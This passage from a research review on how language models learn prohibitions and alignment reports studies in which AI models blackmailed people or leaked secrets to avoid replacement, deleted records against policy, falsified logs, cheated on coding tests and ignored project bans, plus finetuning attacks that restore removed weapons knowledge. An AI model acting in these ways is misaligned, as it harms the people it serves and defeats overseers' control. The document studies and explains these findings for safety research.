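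Results from the six older models in the study, including BERT and GPT-2, support that view. The researchers measured how similar each model's representation of "airplane" was to its representation of "have wings" or "have passengers". Properties that hold in principle scored higher, but they are also more widespread, and the difference nearly disappeared once the researchers controlled for that. GPT-3.5's ratings barely showed the distinction after the same control (p = 0.04), while GPT-4's showed it clearly (p < 0.00001).

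Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan take GPT-4's success as proof that a model can learn the distinction from language alone. However, the newer models were tested differently from the older ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the statements by answering the same questions as the people, while the older models only supplied similarity scores, which may miss much of what a model has learned. OpenAI had also finetuned both newer models to answer questions. The change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is better evidence of progress because both were tested the same way, but nobody outside OpenAI knows what else differed between them.

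None of these tests shows whether a model learned a distinction from explicit statements or from missing examples. To learn that nobody cleans clouds, a model could have used a physics textbook that explains what clouds are made of, or thousands of sentences about cleaning in which the object is always solid. The word-sequence program's failure rules out only the simplest explanation, that a model remembers which phrases it has read. OLMo's training text is public, so a researcher could search it for explicit statements about clouds, but finding one would not prove that the model had learned from it.

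### The word "not" in a question

Prohibitions usually contain a negation, so a model that ignores the word "not" would learn little from them. Labels such as "this is false" do little to stop a model from absorbing a claim in training. Negation in a prompt ought to be easier to handle, because the context includes the "not" when the model answers.

Early models handled negation badly. In 2020 Kassner and Schütze found that models like BERT often filled a blank the same way whether or not the sentence contained a negation. CondaQA, a reading test from 2022, has questions about what the negated statements in a passage imply, and models did poorly on these too. In *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025), Seo, Moon and Lim added negation to the text in existing tests of hallucination detection, in which a model has to spot fabricated content. The models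 did poorly on the negated text, and their judgments were often logically inconsistent.

Recent models still often answer a negated question as if the negation were absent. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, inserted a negation into questions that a model had answered correctly, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" Eight models repeated their original answer (here "Madrid") in 37 to 71 per cent of cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52 per cent of cases and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in 40 per cent, though neither is its developer's strongest model.

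These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary use. Hardly anyone asks what is not the capital of Spain, and a model may reasonably treat the "not" as a mistake. Models were also more likely to repeat an answer the more confident they had been in it. That would fit their treating the "not" as a mistake, but it also fits the researchers' explanation that negation counteracts the original answer, sometimes too weakly to change it.

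*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that models respond to the word "not". The researchers compared the scores of two possible next words after prompts like "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Six open-weight models scored the correct word higher 92 to 97 per cent of the time without the negation, but only 45 to 58 per cent of the time with it. Even so, adding the negation moved the scores in the right direction in at least 95 per cent of cases, though not always far enough to change which word scored higher.

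The researchers traced much of the failure to attention in the middle and later layers, which promoted words associated with the negated concept, such as "frog" after "amphibian". When they stopped those layers from gathering information from the rest of the prompt, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 45 to 66 per cent in Mistral 7B and from 51 to 68 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. In versions of OLMo 2 saved during pretraining, accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply at the start and then partly recovered, which suggests that the shortcut forms early.

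The two papers give different accounts of how models process negation when they handle it correctly. Zhou and colleagues find that models mainly construct the meaning of the negated phrase, so that "not gas" promotes "solid", and suppress the original concept more weakly. Yoon and colleagues find that models suppress the original answer and promote a default answer from the same category, such as Paris for capital cities. The difference may come from the questions used, since "gas" has natural opposites and "the capital of Spain" does not.

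Training can fix much of the problem. Yoon and colleagues amplified the change that "not" already made to a model's scores, more strongly where the model had been more confident, and trained the model to match the amplified scores. In Gemma 3 12B, the share of answers that changed under negation rose from 58 to 97 per cent on questions like those in training, and from 47 to 85 per cent on other kinds. Direct preference optimisation made the model change its answer every time on questions like those in training, but only 43 per cent of the new answers were of the right type, such as a city for a question about capitals. This is presumably because the method doesn't control which answers gain the probability that the original answer loses.

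### Instructions that forbid a word

Someone who writes a rule in a prompt wants the model to obey it, which is a different matter from answering a question about it. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested a simple kind of rule on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The prompt asked for a one-word answer to a question like "The capital of France is" and added an instruction not to use the word "Paris". Rana first measured P₀, the probability that the model would give the forbidden word without the instruction. Over 40,000 replies to 2,500 prompts, the chance of a violation was roughly

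p = 1 / (1 + exp(2.95 − 2.76 × P₀))

This gives a failure rate of 5 per cent for a word the model would never have used anyway and 45 per cent for one it was certain to use, so the instruction is least reliable where it is most needed. Naming the word can also backfire. The instruction raised the word's probability in 27 per cent of the prompts where the model disobeyed and 13 per cent of those where it obeyed. Most failures, however, occurred because the instruction lowered the probability too little.

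Rana's test is unusually harsh because a model limited to one word can't describe Paris in some other way. In the party game Taboo, a player describes a word without using certain related words. *Don't Say It!* (2026) tested three small models on this game. When the prompt did not mention the forbidden words, the models avoided them in only 25 to 34 per cent of their descriptions. Listing the words in the prompt removed most of the violations.

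The wording of an instruction also matters. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models for answers of an exact length and phrased the requirement in different ways. The table shows the average for eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. N is the number of words.

| Instruction | Answers of the right length |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% |
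| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words. | 40.8% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% |

The last instruction has two negatives and did as well as the first, so these results don't show that models handle negative instructions badly in general. Zhan and colleagues also tested positive instructions on nine of the models. Moving the number to the end, as in "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N", lowered compliance from 54.9 to 36.7 per cent. The worst "avoid" instruction scored 33.8 per cent on the same models. The number's position may therefore explain much of that low score.

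*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that models' accuracy differed greatly depending on whether a negation was a prefix or the separate word "not", although the meaning was the same. It also cites Elkins and Chun's audit of ethical decisions, in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77 per cent of the time when the prompt used a simple negation.

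Automatic scoring can exaggerate disobedience. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) asked models to write without a certain letter. GPT-5.5 was marked as failing 58 times, but in 50 of those cases it had used the letter while explaining that the task was infeasible. Claude 4.7 Opus was marked as failing 146 times, 46 of them because it used the letter when restating the rule. A filter that searches an assistant's replies for doses would similarly count "I can't tell you whether to take 400 milligrams" as a violation.

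### Rules against doing what the user asks

A model can obey a rule against a word or letter and still do its task. The dosing rule is harder to follow because it forbids exactly what the user wants. The closest test comes from open-source software, where some projects ban contributions written by AI. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, gave four coding agents bugs to fix in such projects. No agent declined in any of the 118 valid runs. In most runs, the agent had probably never seen the rule, since across all the kinds of rule in the study, agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs.

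The researchers then quoted the ban in a file that the agents load automatically. GPT-5.5 declined in 3 of 30 runs, and the other three agents never declined. When the researchers told agents which rule they had broken and asked them to fix the violation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew its work in 7 of 30 cases and GPT-5.5 in none. Agents complied much more often with rules that only added a step. Quoting a rule that required agents to disclose the use of AI raised Sonnet's compliance from 37 to 77 per cent and GPT-5.5's from 40 to 76 per cent.

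The user had asked for a fix and the rule came from the project, so these agents had to choose between two sources of instructions and weren't necessarily ignoring the word "ban". They also never submitted anything. Yang and colleagues counted a finished fix with a written description as a submission, but an agent might reasonably prepare both and let the user decide whether to send them. A dosing rule in a developer's system prompt would carry more authority than a file in a project folder, so models should follow it more often than they followed these bans.

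In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) checked 6,541 changes that agents had made to real software against the instructions in each project's files. The agents complied more often than not, but the instructions split sharply into those they followed consistently and those they practically never followed. Many of the instructions were ordinary requests, so the result is not specific to prohibitions.

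Newer models appear to seldom take actions that company policy forbids. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on simulated office tasks. They found violations in 40 per cent of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, but most were false claims, disclosures of sensitive data or cases where the model relied on misleading records. Only 13 runs contained an action that a stated policy forbade.

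That figure is low partly because few of the tasks pushed a model toward such an action. Almost all 13 cases came from a single task, in which a calm, senior-sounding user asked the agent to delete records that company policy required it to keep. Each model attempted that task three times, for a total of 57 runs, and in roughly a fifth of them the model tried to delete the records or claimed to have done so.

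## Pretraining experiments: removing material versus adding descriptions

Tests of a finished model rarely show which part of its training text it learned a limit from. Researchers can find out by pretraining several copies of the model, each with one kind of text removed or added. The grammar experiments used the same method, but the models here are larger and the text concerns dangerous facts or bad conduct. Training a single copy can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so researchers seldom train the same version twice, and small differences between copies may be due to chance.

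### Removing dangerous facts

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop a model from learning facts that could help someone build a biological weapon. They were mainly concerned with open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. A little finetuning can make a model stop refusing harmful requests, but it can't teach it a fact it has never read unless the finetuning data contain that fact.

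To find the text to delete, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model pick technical terms out of about 15,000 research papers on subjects such as engineered viruses, which gave a list of 6,178 terms. The stricter of their two main filters deleted every document containing at least two of these terms, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. The milder one differed only in the last stage of training, where a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and kept about half of them. In one test, the list flagged 98 per cent of the relevant documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were relevant. Like some of the researchers who filtered out grammatical constructions, O'Brien and colleagues preferred losing harmless text to leaving relevant text in.

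The researchers then pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about facts that are fairly harmless themselves but tend to accompany dangerous knowledge. A model can score 46 per cent by always choosing the longest answer, so they dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version, in which the model never sees the options together and its answer is whichever of the four it assigns the highest probability.

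On the harder version, the unfiltered model scored 36.3 per cent and the strictly filtered one 24.4 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. On the multiple-choice version, filtering lowered the score from 43.0 to 35.4 per cent, which is still above chance, perhaps because the models had learned general tricks for such questions. The average over four tests of general ability fell by only half a point.

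The unfiltered model scored only 36.3 per cent. If a model can answer a share k of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest, it scores k + (1 − k)/4, so the unfiltered model could answer about 15 per cent of them. The filter reduced that share to roughly zero, which is easier than keeping the same knowledge out of a much larger model.

Some evidence suggests that filtering also works for larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medical knowledge as their test case and filtered out individual tokens instead of whole documents. Token filtering removed as much medical ability as document filtering and harmed other abilities less. Filtering became more effective as the models grew. On medical text, their largest filtered models did only as well as unfiltered models trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power.

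### Retraining the models, or handing them the facts

O'Brien and colleagues next tried to restore the removed knowledge by finetuning the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, on a collection that included the papers the test questions were based on. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of finetuning. The filtered models lasted more than ten times as long and were the most resistant to attack in all but one comparison.

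The researchers concede that 10,000 steps is not many, and that anyone who can run a hundred steps could easily run thousands more. They expect good data to be the bigger obstacle for an attacker, because the WMDP data and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

Finetuning the models on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly disabled circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes dangerous material. Circuit breaking had left the knowledge in the weights, where unrelated training could uncover it. The same finetuning did not increase the filtered models' biology knowledge, because they had never learned the dangerous material.

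Filtering the pretraining data did not stop the models from using facts supplied in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with a particular paper's abstract. Given the abstract, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking did prevent the models from using the abstract, so it complements filtering. No model withstood an attack that combined finetuning with supplying the abstract.

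### False documents

Adding falsehoods might work even better than leaving out the truth, so O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the dangerous papers in two ways. One version replaced names, numbers and technical terms with wrong ones that would look plausible to a non-expert. The other was close to nonsense and constantly referred to the parts of a cell taught in school. The researchers mixed these documents into the last stage of training.

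The false documents did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and they often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology vocabulary to guess better. They also think that rewriting each paper separately failed to create a coherent false belief. If two rewritten papers give the same bacterium different false properties, a model has no particular wrong answer to learn. This explanation fits the success of Slocum and colleagues, whose documents all agreed on one false claim.

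### Not knowing how, and knowing not to

Deleting whole documents provides no indirect negative evidence, so a filtered model may lack a dangerous fact without having learned to withhold it. Suppose the developer of the dosing assistant deletes every document that mentions a dose. When a user asks how much ibuprofen to take, the assistant doesn't know and hasn't learned to decline, so it may well make up a number, which could be more dangerous than the right one. If the user pastes in the leaflet from the packet, the assistant can repeat the dose. And if someone mentions having taken twenty tablets, it may not realise that this is an emergency. An assistant that knows the doses and has learned not to prescribe them could handle all three cases, but how reliably it does so depends on how well its training makes it follow the rule.

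O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training text, but not for propensities, such as writing abusively or trying to help with a harmful request. A model can write abusively without knowing any rare facts. They tested this on two models with 1.7 billion weights from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), one of which was pretrained on text without toxic and harmful material. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt by finetuning. When the prompt contained examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, the filtered model followed those examples considerably more often than the unfiltered model did.

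A model that knows little about a topic may still learn a rule about it later. Rathi and Radford report that developers can align their filtered models on medicine, the topic the filter removed, by training them to respond as intended to medical questions.

### Describing how AI systems behave

The other approach leaves the pretraining text in place and adds descriptions of good conduct. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that pretraining text contains a great deal about AI, including novels about murderous computers and research papers about deceptive ones. A model told that it is an AI assistant may then behave like the AIs in that text. The paper calls the harmful version self-fulfilling misalignment.

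The researchers pretrained models of the same size as those in *Deep Ignorance*. For one version, they filtered out about 9 per cent of the pretraining documents, which left almost no text about AI. For other versions, they kept everything and added synthetic documents, making up about 1 per cent of the text, in which AI systems either behaved well or misbehaved. These documents were written as news articles, research papers, lectures and film plots. For each of 2,671 test scenarios, there were about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation made the right choice, with an explanation of why it had avoided the wrong one.

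Each test question gave the model two options, one of them misaligned. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The researchers also wrote 1,503 questions from a textbook on AI safety and generated no documents for them. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

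| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions | First set after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Extra misbehaviour throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Extra good conduct throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Removed, then good conduct added throughout | 4% | 4% | 7% |
| Extra misbehaviour at the very end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
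| Extra good conduct at the very end | 1% | 1% | 9% |

The baseline score of 45 per cent is close to chance, so it reflects weak preferences more than a tendency to misbehave. The baseline model also chose whichever option came first more often than the other models did. Because the researchers presented every question in both orders, this habit pulls its score towards 50 per cent. That may explain part of the gap between 45 per cent and the 31 per cent for filtering, but it can't explain most of the drop to 9 per cent.

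Adding documents about good conduct clearly did more than filtering, and filtering added little once those documents were included. Filtering out text about AI removes bad examples, but it also leaves the model with hardly any examples of an AI facing such a choice. On a separate personality test, the filtered model gave answers closer to random, which Tice and colleagues take as a sign that it had learned little about how an AI system should behave.

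Most of the benefit didn't require 500 billion tokens of pretraining. For the versions with text added "at the very end", the researchers trained a finished base model on 1 billion more tokens, half of them from synthetic documents. When measured before any further training, these late documents had larger effects than ten times as many documents spread over the whole run.

### What survived later training

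The last column of the table shows the results after supervised finetuning on 2.15 million conversations and then preference training, with a system prompt telling the model to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The model with extra documents about good conduct still chose the misaligned option 25 percentage points less often than the baseline. After finetuning on a further 728 million tokens of Python and multiple-choice questions, the models chose the misaligned option about as often as before.

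The effect of extra documents about misbehaviour depended on when they were added. After further training, the model that had them throughout pretraining misbehaved less than the baseline, at 21 per cent against 34, while the model that had them only at the end of pretraining misbehaved more, at 43 per cent. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure makes bad conduct easier to correct later, but they have no firm explanation, and they trained each version only once.

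Ordinary training can also produce a low score on this test. OLMo 2 7B, a well-trained model of similar size that received none of these documents, chose the misaligned option 8 per cent of the time with the same system prompt. The model with good conduct throughout beat its own baseline by a wide margin but did not beat OLMo 2 7B. The gain over the baseline may shrink as the later stages of training improve.

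Models trained with the documents also averaged 2 to 4 percentage points lower on seven standard benchmarks of general ability, though without repeated runs it is hard to separate this drop from ordinary variation.

Classic stories rewritten to include a loyal AI companion, among them *Huckleberry Finn*, worked far less well than documents about the high-stakes choices in the test. The documents about good conduct also failed to prevent emergent misalignment. Both results suggest that what models learn from such texts applies mainly to situations fairly similar to the ones described.

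### The same documents in a reasoning model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested this on a model much closer to a commercial one. The researchers took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, and made three versions. They trained the first on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI (about 340 million tokens), the second on the same number of documents about misbehaving AI, and the third on neither. All three then went through supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training because it could have hidden the effect of the documents.

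The three models first answered Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions. As expected, the good-conduct version did best and the misconduct version did worst. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and even smaller on the textbook questions. All three also behaved well much more often than the original models.

The next tests used open-ended chat. Among other things, they measured whether the model followed OpenAI's published rules for its models, whether it was deceptive in situations taken from real ChatGPT conversations, and whether it would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. The good-conduct and misconduct versions scored about the same on all but two of these tests. The good-conduct version did better on blackmail, but the misconduct version did better on a benchmark about concern for people's long-term well-being. Both did at least as well as the version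 without documents on every test.

In the last group of tests, the models acted as agents. Some tasks gave them a chance to break rules secretly, and others were coding problems that they could pass only by cheating. The good-conduct version did best on two tests, about colluding with other agents and falsifying logs, and worst on one about checking a long document. Averaged over all the agentic tests, the three versions did not differ significantly.

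If documents about bad AI help as much as documents about good AI, the models probably didn't just imitate the characters. OpenAI suggests that both sets made alignment more salient, which might help a model learn good behaviour during reinforcement learning. The documents might also have made the models better at noticing that they were being tested, in which case the higher chat scores would be weak evidence of how they behave in ordinary use. The experiment didn't distinguish between these explanations.

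Both studies tested models on multiple-choice questions and found the expected order there. They disagree about how much the effect matters, most likely because of the tests they used. Even Tice and colleagues' textbook questions came from writing about AI safety and offered the same kind of choice between two actions. A coding task where a model could cheat doesn't give it a list of actions to choose from, and the task may not resemble a story about an AI that chose honestly.

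Later training differed too. Tice and colleagues used supervised finetuning and preference training, and their models answered with a single letter. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, and its models reasoned in writing before answering, so they could reject the answer they would have given immediately. Every version improved on nearly all the chat tests during reinforcement learning, and these gains were larger than any effect of the documents.

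The amount of text is a weaker explanation. OpenAI says 340 million tokens may be too few, but 500 million had a large effect when Tice and colleagues added them at the end. A bigger model may need more, though, and OpenAI tested only one amount.

### Keeping harmful text and explaining it

Researchers can also combine filtering and adding descriptions by rewriting the harmful text. Maini and colleagues scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and pretrained models on different selections of them. They rewrote pages scoring 1 to 3 to explain the harm. For example, a page about a souvenir postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what the picture shows and why it happened. They turned pages scoring 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why, and then into educational articles about the ethics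 involved.

After pretraining, all the models got the same instruction tuning, which included some safety examples, and they then refused nearly every harmful request. The researchers next finetuned them on school mathematics problems, because harmless finetuning often weakens refusals. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after this finetuning.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered |
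|---|---|
| Unsorted | 38.8% |
| Pages with score 0 only | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education added as well | 20.0% |

Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that never sees unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The rise from 38.8 to 43.8 per cent fits that view, but it is modest, and the published results don't show how much it would vary between training runs. The fall from 43.8 to 20.0 per cent is stronger evidence that adding explanations and refusals helps.

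Moral education lowered the rate by 5.1 points, less than the refusals (8.5) or the rewritten pages (10.2), although the paper credits it with the largest gain. It was added last, when the rate had already fallen, so it had the least room to lower it further. A fair comparison would add each kind of text by itself.

The researchers also tried keeping harmful pages but marking them with a special token meaning "potentially unsafe content", which they inserted at random points so that it made up 5 per cent of each page. When the finished model writes, a search procedure compares several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to be followed by this token. Combined with the other measures, this reduced the compliance rate to about 8 per cent. When they introduced the token only in finetuning, the rate was about 30 per cent.

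Labels had little effect in the experiments on implanted falsehoods, where every false document began with a warning. Here the model is trained on both marked and unmarked text and can learn what distinguishes them. The search procedure then uses that distinction whenever the model generates text, so the method doesn't depend on the marker making the model less likely to produce harmful text on its own.

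Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied when the rewritten pages and refusals first appeared. Their models read only safe text for the first 0, 20, 60 or 100 per cent of 600 billion tokens. With ordinary sampling, the models tested straight after pretraining were safest when the rewritten pages and refusals were introduced after 20 or 60 per cent of the tokens, and least safe when they had read only safe text throughout. With the search procedure, introducing this material from the start worked best, presumably because the model had more practice with the marker.

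This is weaker support for keeping harmful text than it may seem. The study compared training on safe text alone with training on safe text plus refusals and explanations, but it didn't train a model on unsorted text. It would be surprising if refusals didn't help. All five researchers had also worked on *Safety Pretraining* and reused its data and model design, so the result isn't independent confirmation.

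The results count against one explanation, that models trained on safe text do badly because they know less. The safe-only model answered 6.0 per cent of questions on a trivia test, while the model that had the added material from the start answered 12.7 per cent. But the model that got the material after 60 per cent of training answered only 5.8 per cent, and it was among the safest.

### Toxic text and later control

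In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added harmful text to the pretraining data without explaining it. They trained models with about a billion weights on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, varying the posts' share of the total from 0 to 25 per cent. They then applied several methods for reducing toxicity. The table shows an automatic rater's toxicity scores for the models' text, from 0 to 100, where higher scores mean more toxic text.

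| Method | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised finetuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Before any treatment, the model pretrained with 4chan data was more toxic than the one pretrained without it. It was less toxic after each treatment, though only slightly after supervised finetuning. With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan made up about 10 per cent of the pretraining data, and it rose again at higher shares.

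Steering shifts a model's internal activity away from the direction that represents toxicity while it writes. Li and colleagues think it works better here because of how the model stores the concept. A network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. They measure the overlap, or entanglement, of feature i as

E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all other features j

where each v is a direction of length 1. If the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for, say, politics, then moving the activity one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units along the politics direction. In a toy network with four dimensions and 12 features, features that were rare in training overlapped more with others, and the overlap fell as the researchers added examples. Clean text contains little abuse, so a model trained on it may store toxicity in a direction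 that it also uses for harmless things.

Strong steering also damages ordinary writing, and it hurt the 4chan model more, raising its loss on web text to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the clean model. The last row of the table is therefore not quite a fair comparison. But the 4chan model with weak steering produced less toxic text than the clean model with strong steering, and its loss was only 2.65, so its advantage isn't just due to stronger steering.

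The benefit extended to deliberate attacks, though less clearly. Li and colleagues searched for strings of characters that would make each model comply with 200 harmful requests. Without steering, the attacks worked about 80 per cent of the time on both models. With strong steering, they worked 46 per cent of the time on the clean model and 38.5 per cent on the other.

### Why removal helps in some experiments and not in others

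The distinction between knowledge and propensities explains only part of the disagreement, because removing text about AI changed how Tice and colleagues' models chose between honesty and deception, which is a propensity. Removing text may matter more when the text describes the role that the model will later play. A story about a deceitful AI assistant shows a model told "You are an AI assistant" how such a character acts, while a forum post shows only how some people write. If this is right, deleting bad examples of the assistant's own role could help even where deleting abusive text in general does not. Nobody has directly compared the two.

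The results also depend on when researchers measure them. The 4chan model and the model trained on text about misbehaving AI throughout pretraining were both worse before treatment and better after it. A researcher who tested only the pretrained models would have advised removing both kinds of text.

What the developer teaches after the deletion also matters. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could still learn suitable behaviour on medical questions, which counts against the idea that a model must read harmful material before it can learn to refuse it. Maini and colleagues' safe-only model also had safety training, but harmless finetuning weakened its effect. Filtered models may therefore be able to learn a rule but lose it more easily. The studies used different topics, filters and tests, so this is only a possible way to reconcile their results.

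Some developers already combine data filtering with safety training in the same model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and unnecessary personal data before pretraining, then training a separate copy of the model on the principles it should follow and merging what that copy learned into the final model.

Removal suits facts that an assistant never needs for a legitimate reply, such as how to make a virus more infectious. But an assistant needs to know doses to recognise an overdose or a misread label. For the dosing rule, it is probably better to keep the pharmacology in the pretraining text and add documents in which an assistant that knows the dose sends the user to a pharmacist. The results from OpenAI suggest testing the finished assistant in long, realistic conversations, since documents that change its answers to multiple-choice questions may have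 little effect on the rest of its behaviour.

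## How AI developers teach rules, and how they check them

Developers usually write a document, called a model spec or constitution, that describes how a model should behave. They then finetune the model on demonstrations of that behaviour. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also trained models on documents that describe the intended behaviour. They had more success than OpenAI, which trained a reasoning model on documents about well-behaved AI and found little difference outside multiple-choice questions.

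### Documents that explain the demonstrations

Demonstrations don't specify what the model should learn from them. If an assistant repeatedly says in chats that it prefers cream cheese to Brie, that could reflect a liking for cheap food, for American food or simply for cream cheese. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on documents before finetuning can determine which preference it learns. They wrote a spec, generated a varied collection of documents discussing it, trained a model on them, and then finetuned the model on chats.

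In the cheese example, two specs gave different reasons for the same preferences, one appealing to affordability and the other to American values. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each spec, then finetuned both copies on the same cheese chats. The affordability copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the American values copy endorsed pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained only on the documents showed these values less strongly, so the chats mattered even though they were only about cheese.

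According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, a news report on the full paper, the documents had to present the preference as a consequence of the value; including both in the same training data wasn't enough.

Two developers could therefore train dosing assistants on the same refusals and get different results. One might add documents explaining that a safe dose depends on things the assistant can't see, such as the user's weight and other medicines. The other might explain that the company wants to avoid lawsuits. If the cheese result carries over, the first assistant would be more likely to refuse to say how much worming medicine to give a dog, and the second would be more likely to refuse a question about tenancy law.

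Li and colleagues also tried the method on agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent does something unethical to protect itself or its goals. In the test, the model handles a company's email, reads that it may be replaced, and has a chance to prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. The finetuning chats were much simpler, each with one question and one reply. The spec explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The table shows how often two Qwen models with 32 billion weights took the harmful action.

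| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None of the following | 68% | 54% |
| Chats with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then chats | 5% | 7% |

The middle row is based on the first stage of deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason about its spec before replying. The documents helped the older model far more than the newer one. They also cut the number of chats needed for a given result by a factor of 10 to 60. But as the number of chats approached 80,000, Qwen3 came close to zero with or without the documents, provided the chats included written reasoning. A developer with plenty of good demonstrations might gain little from adding documents, although a harder test could still show a difference.

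The test differed from the chats in form, but it was about self-preservation, and so was much of the spec. The result is good evidence that a model can act on what documents describe, and weaker evidence that it will behave well in situations the spec's writers didn't foresee. The training also started from finished chat models, whereas the method normally starts from a base model, which has not yet learned that it is an assistant with a particular name, as one of the researchers explained in the forum discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*.

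### Demonstrations with reasons

Anthropic has used similar methods on its own products. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models, from 2025, sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the models' safety training consisted of chats without tools. The researchers concluded that this left a gap, so when a model had to act as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned from pretraining text about AI systems, including those in science fiction.

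The first remedy was to train on situations very similar to the test. The researchers generated about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant had a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and kept only those in which it behaved well. They measured the result on Claude Sonnet 4 with three tests in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows the average rate of misbehaviour.

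| Finetuning data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good choices | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good choices with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more transcripts | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the first dataset lowered the rate by only a third, even though the assistant made the right choice in every transcript. For the second dataset, the researchers added an instruction to the system prompt, such as to oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. They removed it before training. The assistant made the same choices, but its replies now tended to discuss the ethics of the situation instead of ignoring the temptation.

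The advice dataset was the least like the test. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to act more freely without human approval. The assistant only gives advice and faces no temptation itself. Even so, 3 million tokens of such chats worked as well as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test.

These comparisons suggest that giving reasons works better than bare demonstrations, but they don't cleanly isolate the effect of the reasons. In the last step of producing the advice dataset, Claude rewrote each reply with the relevant part of the constitution in view. When the researchers left out this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no training. Yet the unrevised replies also gave advice about ethical problems and presumably contained reasons. The rewriting may have improved the reasons or something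 else about the replies, such as how carefully they treated the people involved.

Kutasov and colleagues also report that misbehaviour fell further when well-behaved replies in training were preceded by a system prompt telling the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. This technique is the reverse of inoculation, and its effect fits the earlier arguments about loss. Good conduct is surprising after such a prompt, so the model has more to learn from it.

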